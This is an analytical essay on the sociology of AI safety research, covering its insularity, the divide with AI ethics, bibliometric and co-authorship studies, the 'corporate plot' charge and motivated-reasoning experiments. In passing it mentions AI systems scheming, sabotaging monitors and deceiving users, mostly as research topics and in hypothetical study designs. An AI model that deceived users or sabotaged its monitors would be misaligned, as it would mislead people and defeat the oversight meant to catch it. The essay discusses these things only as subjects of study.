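Safety researchers have protected their autonomy mainly from universities and academic peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that they built their own training programmes, non-profits and forums, where they can publish at once. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, justified this by pointing out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. His complaint is fair, and machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before review.

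But the replacement gives insiders more control. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members. Working professionally on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, is not enough. The official route is to write good posts, which is a test of quality rather than politics, but existing members decide what is good. Separation from mainstream research causes problems even when nobody intends to exclude anyone. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, told Transformer that newcomers who ignore mainstream conferences tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

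### Broad definitions and narrow practice

Official definitions of AI safety are broad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. Its stated aim was to reduce "unintended and harmful behavior" in AI systems, which would include a hiring program that discriminates against women. In practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a narrower concept, with researchers focusing on catastrophes and increasingly treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. They infer this concept from how researchers and organisations speak and act, which shows that it is in use but not how widely. They want political discussions of AI safety to include people who study bias and surveillance.

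The narrow concept also affects what companies do. Frontier labs publish frameworks that set thresholds at which a dangerous capability requires new safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects) and AI safety. These ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Many of these routes bypassed university departments, which helps explain why the field could develop its own standards.

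When Shazeda Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the announcement described understanding this culture as "crucial to evaluating" its members' claims. A critic who knows the culture can better judge where to look, such as at a forecast that only the forecaster's friends have checked, but cannot conclude from this that the forecast is wrong.

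### What the papers leave out

To measure the boundary between safety and ethics research, Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, and overtook ethics in 2025. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only incidentally, and none named Black communities.

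Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to file work on social bias under ethics unless it mainly concerned the risks of highly capable systems, and they acknowledge that this rule partly explains why research on race falls under ethics. The rule also affects, to some extent, the number of safety papers that mention race, which they consider free of the problem, because a paper about racism in chatbots would usually have been filed under ethics and left out of that count.

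Their study of vocabulary is more convincing. Of 254 papers that focused on race, across all categories, three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others studied safety techniques and found that training models to avoid toxic language, or to follow human preferences, harmed speakers of African American English. A side effect of a safety technique is a safety problem by almost any definition, so these papers are the best evidence that relevant findings end up outside the field. Gatekeepers may not have excluded them, however, since authors choose their own words and often their own conferences.

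Conferences may also give an incomplete picture of the field. In Silva and Oduro's count, only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about scheming by AI systems, methods of controlling them, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva and Oduro see this as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes it warns about. A simpler explanation is that researchers publish this work elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and that researchers often discuss new results in preprints and blog posts. If conferences miss most of the work on catastrophic risk, they may also miss some of the work on social harm.

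### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together rather than what the papers say. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers. They classed authors as safety researchers if their papers matched only safety terms, as ethics researchers if their papers matched only ethics terms, and as mixed otherwise. They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

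They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side. However, 51% of the people in the network were mixed, so the figure describes the specialists better than everyone else. The mixed group is probably too large, because a single term from the other list was enough to put someone in it.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two sides depends on a handful of people. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people, the figure was still 52.9%, which weakens their conclusion. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which some people have far more co-authors than others, and would exist without any divide.

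A different measure isolates the divide better and shows a moderate separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

### Other explanations for the split

None of these counts includes anyone's policy views. There is good evidence that people write with colleagues who share their training, use the same methods and attend the same conferences, and that alone may explain who writes with whom.

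Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that the two groups often work on the same problem for different purposes. For example, both study how to explain an AI system's outputs, but ethics researchers tend to ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it helps someone monitor and control the model. The abstracts have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent similarity by making everyone's prose more uniform. If the rest is real, the two literatures grew closer while the public quarrel got worse.

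In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, to learn why so few of them do research with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, but the disciplines largely agreed about the severity of four risks, including human extinction. Respondents rated obstacles to research with people on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3, while damage to their careers scored 0.93. The pressure some interviewees described concerned methods. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in" the questions the student thought important.

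These answers suggest that the split comes more from training and resources than from politics. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and its participants are probably friendlier to the other side than most. The survey also covered research methods, not policy positions, so a political penalty could have gone unreported.

Safety and ethics researchers share many policy views, which is the strongest reason to doubt that policy tests produced the divide between them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that both groups distrust technology companies, want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. A gatekeeper cannot use a shared position to tell the groups apart. They did quarrel over the pause letter of March 2023, so a useful study would compare collaboration before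 and after that date, and would also compare safety and ethics with two technical subfields that have no political quarrel. Roytburg and Miller combined the data from all years and compared their network only with randomised versions of itself, so their method cannot separate the effects of politics from those of ordinary specialisation.

### The critique from AI ethics

Ethics scholars have criticised both the reasoning of AI safety and the people who do it. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, do both in their position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They mainly attack longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. A longtermist can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly unlimited number of future lives, and the result will outweigh any present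 injustice. They object that nobody can check such probabilities by repeated trials, as anyone can with the odds of a coin flip. Researchers get them by polling experts about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that a focus on extinction is convenient for AI companies because it does not threaten their profits.

The objection about probabilities is serious, and it would be just as serious coming from a company. The point about profits might explain why the idea attracts money, but it is irrelevant to whether AI could kill everyone. The case for AI safety also doesn't depend on longtermism. If the chance of extinction this century were 10%, protecting people alive today would be reason enough to act. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can defend a number like 10%, and Müller and Spielkamp's argument is strongest on that question.

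Safety researchers' replies to critics like these have been mixed. Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints each side made in the months around the pause letter. Some safety researchers answered the argument, saying that AI capabilities were growing unpredictably, that nobody had a method for making a powerful system's goals compatible with human ones, and that critics had given no sound reason to dismiss the danger. Critics had also traced the field's ideas to eugenics. The reply was that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, which is correct, since an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true.

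Other replies addressed the critics' allegiance. Some people dismissed ethics scholars' concerns as a fight over status, or as politically one-sided "pet issues". Ethics scholars likewise dismissed worry about extinction as a fetish or a pseudo-religion. Bristow and colleagues gathered examples rather than taking a sample, so they can show that both kinds of reply occurred but not which was more common.

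They also suggest why the exchange became so personal. In their view, the main underlying disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who considers this nearly impossible needs another explanation for why intelligent people keep talking about it, and bad motives are an easy one.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged the field's forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly no matter how fast the tools improve. They also opposed policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and wanted governments to make society more resilient instead. Those positions would have given the field an easy reason to ignore them if it had judged critics by their policy views.

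The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland, engaged with them. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, published a long reply disputing the essay's claims about how slowly people adopt AI. Later in 2025, members of the two groups wrote a joint article about what they agreed on, including that alignment was unsolved and that companies should be more transparent.

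These replies addressed the argument, and the joint article went further than most academic disputes do. But Narayanan and Kapoor were already well known and would have been hard to ignore, so their experience is weak evidence of how the field would treat a graduate student who made the same case in a grant application.

### The charge that safety is a corporate plot

Safety researchers also face this kind of dismissal. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to commentators who see warnings about AI as a way to raise companies' share prices. It distinguishes three versions of the charge. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be good at office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is that companies seek regulatory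 capture, exaggerating the danger so that governments will trust only a few large firms and ban their competitors.

Alexander first answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. He also lists people who gave up money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

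Alexander's second answer is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence. He did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he talked publicly about getting rival organisations to cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that all three plots would be foolish business strategies.

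This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, though some details are weaker. Alexander says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This encourages readers to discount LeCun's opinion because of where he works, which is the habit Alexander criticises in the article.

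A milder version of the charge could still be true, because people can profit from sincere beliefs. Amodei may have meant every word in 2013 and may still benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about convenience does not require anyone to be lying either. A critic can test this version by reading the proposed rules and working out whom they would burden, without any theory about the proposer's motives.

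Former OpenAI employees described pressures that are hard to reconcile with the view that warnings about AI's dangers are advertising. One told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers before publication, mostly to see how they would make the company look. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These accounts concern only one company, and Transformer also accuses company leaders of using general warnings to present themselves as the responsible developers. Both can be true, because a chief executive who warns about future superintelligence may improve a company's reputation, while a researcher who documents a fault in its current product may damage it. Critics who dismiss all safety research as hype would therefore also dismiss the findings that companies have the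 most reason to keep quiet.

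## Do people's policy loyalties change how they read evidence?

People who call AI safety a corporate plot think its researchers believe what suits them, and some safety researchers think the same of their critics. Psychologists call this kind of belief motivated reasoning. Most of their experiments have been on students and the general public, with a few on social scientists, so the results apply to AI researchers only by analogy.

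### How people justify what they want to believe

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, but that their wishes affect what they draw on to build that case. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, then reason sensibly from that lopsided sample. She feels objective because she does not notice that she searched her memory selectively.

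People also scrutinize evidence more closely when it contradicts their views. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Participants were harsher about the methods of the study that contradicted them, complaining of small samples or missing controls. But the experimenters had given them criticisms to use. Before participants saw those criticisms, when they had read only one study, it swayed all of them, whatever their opinion. Kunda concluded that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and believe it if they can't. If she is right, experts can dismiss unwelcome evidence more easily than students can, because they can think of more objections to any study.

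In her own experiments, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that it endangered women's health. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. In a later study, participants who had reason to dislike a finding rated its methods as weaker than other participants did, but they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones.

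Wanting to be accurate can reduce these biases. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others considered more alternatives and made fewer hasty errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. These people had no reason to prefer a particular answer. In a field with a political litmus test, the people a researcher must justify herself to already prefer a particular answer, so accountability to them might make her reasoning worse.

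### Why loyalty can be rational for one person and costly for everyone

The legal scholar Dan Kahan applied this idea to group membership. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group.

Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary American who is wrong about climate change has no effect on the climate, because one person's vote and shopping are too small to matter. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust and perhaps her job, so it makes sense for her to read the evidence the way her group does. When everyone does this, the public takes longer to agree on facts that affect them all, and bad policies last longer. Nobody can fix this alone, since a person who changes her mind faces the social consequences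 without changing the policy. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin by each adding one more animal.

They stress that facts rarely become symbols of group membership. Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics kill bacteria. A litmus test can turn a fact into such a symbol. Whether today's methods for monitoring AI will work on stronger models is a factual question. But if colleagues treat a "yes" as a sign that someone opposes a pause, supporters of a pause have a reason to avoid saying it, and perhaps to avoid believing it.

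The argument about consequences fits citizens better than specialists. A safety researcher has more reason than most people to get the answer right, because her error could influence whether a company releases a dangerous model, and a rival may expose it. She also has more to lose by offending her group, because her colleagues may control her salary as well as her social life. The theory does not predict which of these pressures will affect her judgment more.

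### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on 1,111 American adults in 2013. They wanted to know whether people disagree about scientific evidence because they are bad at interpreting it, or whether people who are good at interpreting it use their skill to defend their side. They first measured each participant's political outlook and numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Then they described an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes, with these results:

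| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The right way to judge the cream is to compare rates of improvement, as McGill OSS's *When Numbers Get Politicized* does. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 improved, or 75%. Of the 128 who did not use it, 107 improved, or 84%. People were therefore less likely to get better with the cream than without it. Comparing the 223 users who improved with the 75 who did not makes the cream look effective, but it ignores the people who went without. Comparing 223 with 107 is also a mistake, because more than twice as many people used the cream as did not. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

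Other participants saw the same numbers in a table comparing cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. For both topics, the experimenters swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the right answer was that the cream or the ban worked in one version and that it made things worse in the other. Each person saw only one version.

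Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about a skin cream, liberals and conservatives did equally well, and more numerate people did better. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% answered correctly about the skin cream, but only 57% did about the gun ban. In the gun-ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it supported their side than when it supported the other, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

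Their explanation was that working out the rates takes effort. Numerate people accepted the quick answer like everyone else when it was welcome, but checked it and found the mistake when it wasn't. This is the same uneven scrutiny that Kunda described. But the evidence that numeracy made it worse was weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been quite small.

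### The replications

Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test with a sample large enough to have a good chance of finding the effect. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. They did not confirm that numeracy increases political bias. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophy paper about the experiment, lists several other teams that failed to find the reported effects.

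Defenders could dispute some of the early failures to replicate the effect. A 2017 guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, questioned whether one study that claimed not to replicate it had really tested it. That objection is harder to make against *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. It found that more numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not they liked the answer.

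Stagnaro and colleagues still found that people were more accurate when the result suited their politics. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, another American study, reported the same pattern, with a political gap of similar size at every level of numeracy. So there is fair evidence that politics affects how people read a table, but little evidence remains that it affects clever people more. Many AI safety researchers are very good at mathematics. This probably doesn't protect them completely, but there is no good reason to think it makes them especially partisan.

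### How prior beliefs can look like bias

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. They argue that the usual designs often cannot show that politics caused the difference, so these experiments may not reveal motives at all. Experimenters can randomly assign which table a participant sees, but not her politics. Liberals and conservatives also hold different beliefs about guns before they arrive, and someone with no wish to reach any particular conclusion should still be more suspicious of a result that surprises her.

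Suppose two AI researchers, Ana and Ben, read a study that finds that monitors will catch sabotage by much more capable models. Before reading it, Ana, who supports a pause, gave this claim a 20% chance of being true, while Ben, who opposes a pause, gave it 80%. They agreed about everything else. Both thought the study was as likely to be sound as flawed. They expected a sound study to reach the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one to favour monitors half the time, whatever the truth was.

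Before reading the result, Ana would have put the probability that a sound study would favour monitors at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. For a flawed study, the probability is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she should now think there is a 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%, chance that this study is sound. Ben's figure for a sound study is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so he should now think the chance is 60%.

Ana and Ben used the same rule and gave the result the same weight, although to an onlooker both appear to be judging the methods by the conclusion. Each thought the result had a probability of 0.7 if monitors work and 0.3 if they do not, so each multiplied the odds that monitors work by 7/3. Ana's belief that they work rose from 20% to 37% and Ben's rose from 80% to 90%, so they now disagree slightly less than before.

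Kunda knew of this objection, which psychologists had raised in the 1970s, and included men in her caffeine study to try to answer it. The men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women, but they had nothing to fear from the article. Kahan's answer, on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, is to test people on new issues about which they have no real opinion yet. If partisans still disagree about the evidence, existing beliefs about that issue cannot be the reason. But people bring general expectations to new subjects. Someone who distrusts large companies, for example, already has a view of any safety claim such a company might make.

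The objection is also weaker against the gun experiment than against studies that ask whether research is convincing. Participants had to report what the table showed, and the right answer did not depend on what they believed about guns. Prior beliefs could still have affected their answers, since a person unsure of her arithmetic might reasonably have taken a surprising result as a sign that she had made a mistake. Stagnaro and colleagues found that the political gap remained when they took prior beliefs into account. This suggests that beliefs do not explain the whole gap, but some doubt remains because a questionnaire measures beliefs only roughly.

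Ana and Ben could still be biased even if they updated perfectly. If Ana started at 20% because everyone she respects thinks monitors are hopeless, that influence will still affect her judgement each time she applies the formula to a later study. A litmus test could therefore distort a field by affecting what its members believed at the start or who was allowed to join, even if they all reason correctly from the evidence they read.

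### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

Professional researchers might do better than the public, since accuracy is their job. The largest direct test used an experiment by Nate Breznau and two colleagues, who gave 158 social scientists in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The organisers first asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

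Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later compared the estimates with the researchers' opinions. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. The unadjusted averages hardly differed, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. A negative number means that immigration lowers support for welfare. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the gap grew to 0.085. A difference of that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd.

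They traced most of this gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes, such as health and housing, into one score;
- whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by net arrivals each year;
- whether to use a statistical model that allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every country in the survey;
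- whether to add the 2016 survey to those from 1996 and 2006.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and found that pro- and anti-immigration teams had picked combinations whose averages differed by 0.058, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. Each choice is defensible, so a team could reach its preferred answer without doing anything a colleague would call dishonest.

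Other participants had also graded each team's plan without knowing who wrote it or what the team found. Moderate teams got the best grades on average. This could mean that strong opinions lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau note that the graders may simply have preferred conventional methods, which are not always the most accurate.

The original experiment's conclusion was that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau attribute this to the first analysis holding modelling choices constant, which would hide any effect ideology had by changing those choices. Their reasoning is sound, but it explains the original result only if ideology did have such an effect.

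Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say there was no ideological bias. They reproduced the published numbers but found that the result depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. The analysis adjusted for discipline by comparing teams with the same disciplinary mix, so four teams whose mix no other team shared in effect dropped out. Those teams had supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the theory of ideological bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include them, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

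Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that, across 84 versions of the analysis, ideology made a significant difference only in the published version and two similar ones. A commenter on the article noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare, so it is not obvious which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want.

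Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. In their original paper's own check, ideology mattered in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis, by a looser standard of significance. Neither count settles the question, because each pair of authors chose which versions were reasonable enough to include.

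The critics have the better case. The simple averages show almost no gap, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the adjusted result depends on four teams. Borjas and Breznau gave a good reason to adjust for discipline, which affects both politics and methods, but did not explain why it would hide the effect almost completely in the simple averages. They also described their work as exploratory. The experiment shows how much freedom analysts have with the same data, but not that their politics guides how they use that freedom.

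Experiments on peer review avoid some of these problems because the experimenters decide what a study finds. Borjas and Breznau cite one in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Every copy had the same methods, but some reported that the activists had higher well-being than other students, and others reported that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being. In a Norwegian experiment, researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. These results are good evidence that experts judge methods partly by conclusions. But as Ana and Ben show, a reviewer can do that because the finding surprised her, without wanting it to be false.

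### Do politically slanted findings fail more often?

If political loyalty corrupted research on a large scale, findings that pleased the majority of a field should fail more often when other scientists repeat the work. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Diego Reinero and colleagues tested this in psychology, where most researchers are liberal. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the study together and agree on the test in advance, so it is harder for either side to dismiss the result.

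The team took 194 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. Six doctoral students with a mix of political views and a separate group of ordinary Americans read the abstracts and rated how liberal or conservative each finding was. Singal (2019) gives examples in *Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?* One finding the raters considered liberal was that white people kept their distance from black people when they feared appearing racist. One they considered conservative was that students who had looked at erotic centrefolds rated other nude people as less attractive.

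Liberal findings replicated as well as conservative ones. The team found modest evidence that strongly slanted work of either kind was less likely to replicate. According to Singal, who reported on an early version of the paper, such work was 34% less likely to replicate by the students' ratings but only 6% less likely by the public's. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the two sets of ratings of the same articles gave such different results. The strength of the original statistics predicted replication much more consistently.

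This is reassuring about whether results are reliable, but the headline of the team members' summary in Scientific American, *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, goes further than the evidence. A replication tests whether an experiment gives the same result twice, not whether researchers asked the right question, interpreted the answer fairly, or left an awkward study unpublished. Most of the 194 findings were also politically neutral or close to it, so the study is weaker evidence about the most heated subjects. AI safety has the further problem that nobody can replicate a forecast about superintelligence.

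### Salaries as a rival explanation

Money could bias how people read evidence even if they felt no loyalty to colleagues. When a researcher at a frontier lab concludes that monitoring works, critics may blame her loyalty to colleagues who oppose a pause, but her employer also profits if she is right. A campaigner who concludes that monitoring is hopeless may likewise depend on donations from people who are frightened of AI.

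Kunda's evidence fits this kind of interest better than it fits group loyalty. The caffeine drinkers had something to lose if the article was true, but they did not belong to a rival camp. She also describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a green cab had caused an accident. They were told that a witness had said the cab was green, and how likely a green cab was before considering the witness. People usually ignore that probability, but participants who answered as though they were the green cab company's lawyer used it, and they gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare.

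The experimenters assigned the role at random, so differences in prior belief cannot explain the result. Researchers cannot randomly assign lifelong political allegiance, so the evidence about interests is better controlled in this respect. But it is also narrow, because playing a lawyer for a few minutes is very different from having a career at a company. Some participants may also have given the answer a lawyer would give without believing it. Kunda added that the role might just have made people think harder. In this experiment, it led them to a relevant fact that neutral participants had missed, which is a good reason to hear from interested critics but does little to justify letting them decide.

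If money biases researchers' judgements, they should be easier on their own company's models than on a competitor's, and their judgements should change when they leave or sell their shares. If group loyalty is responsible, they should be easier on anyone in their camp, and a new job should make little difference as long as they keep the same friends. A study to test this would have to follow people from before they were hired, because those who already believe that a company can build AI safely are more likely to join one.

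Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with a reviewer's shares or employer but not with her friendships. A rule that excluded reviewers because of who their friends are would itself be a political litmus test.

### What a test on AI researchers would need

Surveys have asked AI researchers how likely they think extinction is, and forecasting exercises have brought sceptics together with people worried about the risk to debate it. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether a researcher's position on pausing AI development changes how they read the same technical result. People who say that supporters or opponents of a pause misread the evidence are relying on personal impressions and on studies of how people read evidence about other topics, such as guns, caffeine and immigration.

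Such an experiment is feasible. For *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) recruited 2,425 economists in 19 countries to a randomised experiment on ideological bias, so busy professionals will take part in this kind of research. The simplest version for AI safety would copy the skin cream design. Some researchers would judge from a set of numbers whether a monitor catches ordinary software faults, and others would judge from the same numbers whether it catches sabotage by an AI model. The experimenters would need a harder problem than a table with four numbers, and would have to ask participants beforehand how well they expected monitors to work. Without that question, Tappin and colleagues' objection would apply in full.

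A more realistic version would give many teams the same records of an AI model's behaviour and ask whether it had tried to deceive its users. The organisers would ask about policy views first, as Breznau and his colleagues did, but they would also publish in advance how they would group the teams and which adjustments they would make, to prevent a repeat of the argument over the four missing teams. They would need many participants on both sides, which may be difficult in a small field. They would also need to keep the answers about policy secret, even from themselves. Borjas and Breznau suspected that some opponents of immigration had posed as moderates because the organisers could see their replies, and AI researchers who fear for a grant or a job have the same reason to hide their views.

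## Why do people hide views that others around them share?

Borjas and Breznau suspected that some opponents of immigration had posed as moderates because the organisers could see their answers. The economist Timur Kuran named this behaviour in a 1987 paper, *Preference Falsification, Policy Continuity and Collective Conservatism*. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, because of social pressure. Keeping quiet does not directly mislead anyone, but it also makes it harder to tell what a group thinks.

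Kuran argues that someone who speaks against a popular policy will probably not change it, but may lose friends or a job. She therefore speaks only if hiding her view bothers her more than the likely penalty, which shrinks as more people speak. A group can keep a policy that most of its members dislike because each is waiting for others to speak first.

Suppose ten employees of an AI company privately agree with an open letter. The first would sign it alone, the second would sign if one colleague had, the third if two had, and so on up to the tenth, who would sign if nine had. All ten sign. Now suppose the second employee is slightly more nervous and wants to see two names first. Only the first employee signs, although all ten still agree with the letter.

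Tegmark's offer to let employees sign only if enough colleagues also signed would solve this problem. Nobody in the example needs more than nine others to sign, so an organiser who collected the conditions in private could publish all ten names at once. The employees would have to trust the organiser with their names.

Kuran used the same reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people, including those who take part in them. If many people are waiting for others to act first, a small event can lead them all to act. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, within days of one researcher's resignation from Anthropic, fit this pattern. But the executives may simply have been responding to public alarm, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of them already held the view.

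### Why a loyal member keeps quiet

Kuran's account doesn't explain why a community would penalise a loyal member for an honest opinion. The economist Glenn Loury offered an answer in 1994, which Morris (2001) quotes and develops in *Political Correctness*. Loury observed that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing. If everyone knows that people lose their standing for making certain remarks, faithful members will tend to avoid those remarks. A listener who hears one can then reasonably conclude that the speaker is less likely to be faithful.

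The inference gets more accurate as people act on it. Imagine a community that supports a pause in AI development, in which forty members think current methods of monitoring AI work well. Thirty of them support the pause anyway, and ten secretly oppose it. If all forty praise the methods openly, one in four of those speaking opposes the pause. If twenty of the supporters go quiet to avoid suspicion, the share rises to one in two. Once only two supporters are still talking, it is ten in twelve. The listeners have judged the odds correctly at every stage, but the community no longer hears from 28 pause supporters who think monitoring works.

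Morris turned the argument into a mathematical model of an adviser and a decision maker. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she said so, a policy maker would take her advice seriously, but would also think she was more likely to be racist, since racists give the same advice. She might therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. She could do this even if she cares only about the public goals they share, because she may expect to advise on many later questions and want the policy maker to listen.

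The same model can describe advice about AI. Suppose an official thinks a monitoring method is as likely to work as not. His adviser has run trials that point to the right answer 80% of the time. The official thinks there is a 90% chance that she is unbiased, and a 10% chance that she is a company loyalist who would say the method works whatever she found. If she reports honestly and says it does not work, he knows she is no loyalist, and he lowers his estimate that it works from 50% to 20%. If she says it works, Morris's formula for his new estimate is

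(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ),

where λ is the chance that she is unbiased and γ is the accuracy of her evidence. With these numbers it comes to 75%. If he had thought her only 50% likely to be unbiased, it would have been 60%, so her reputation determines how much good her advice can do.

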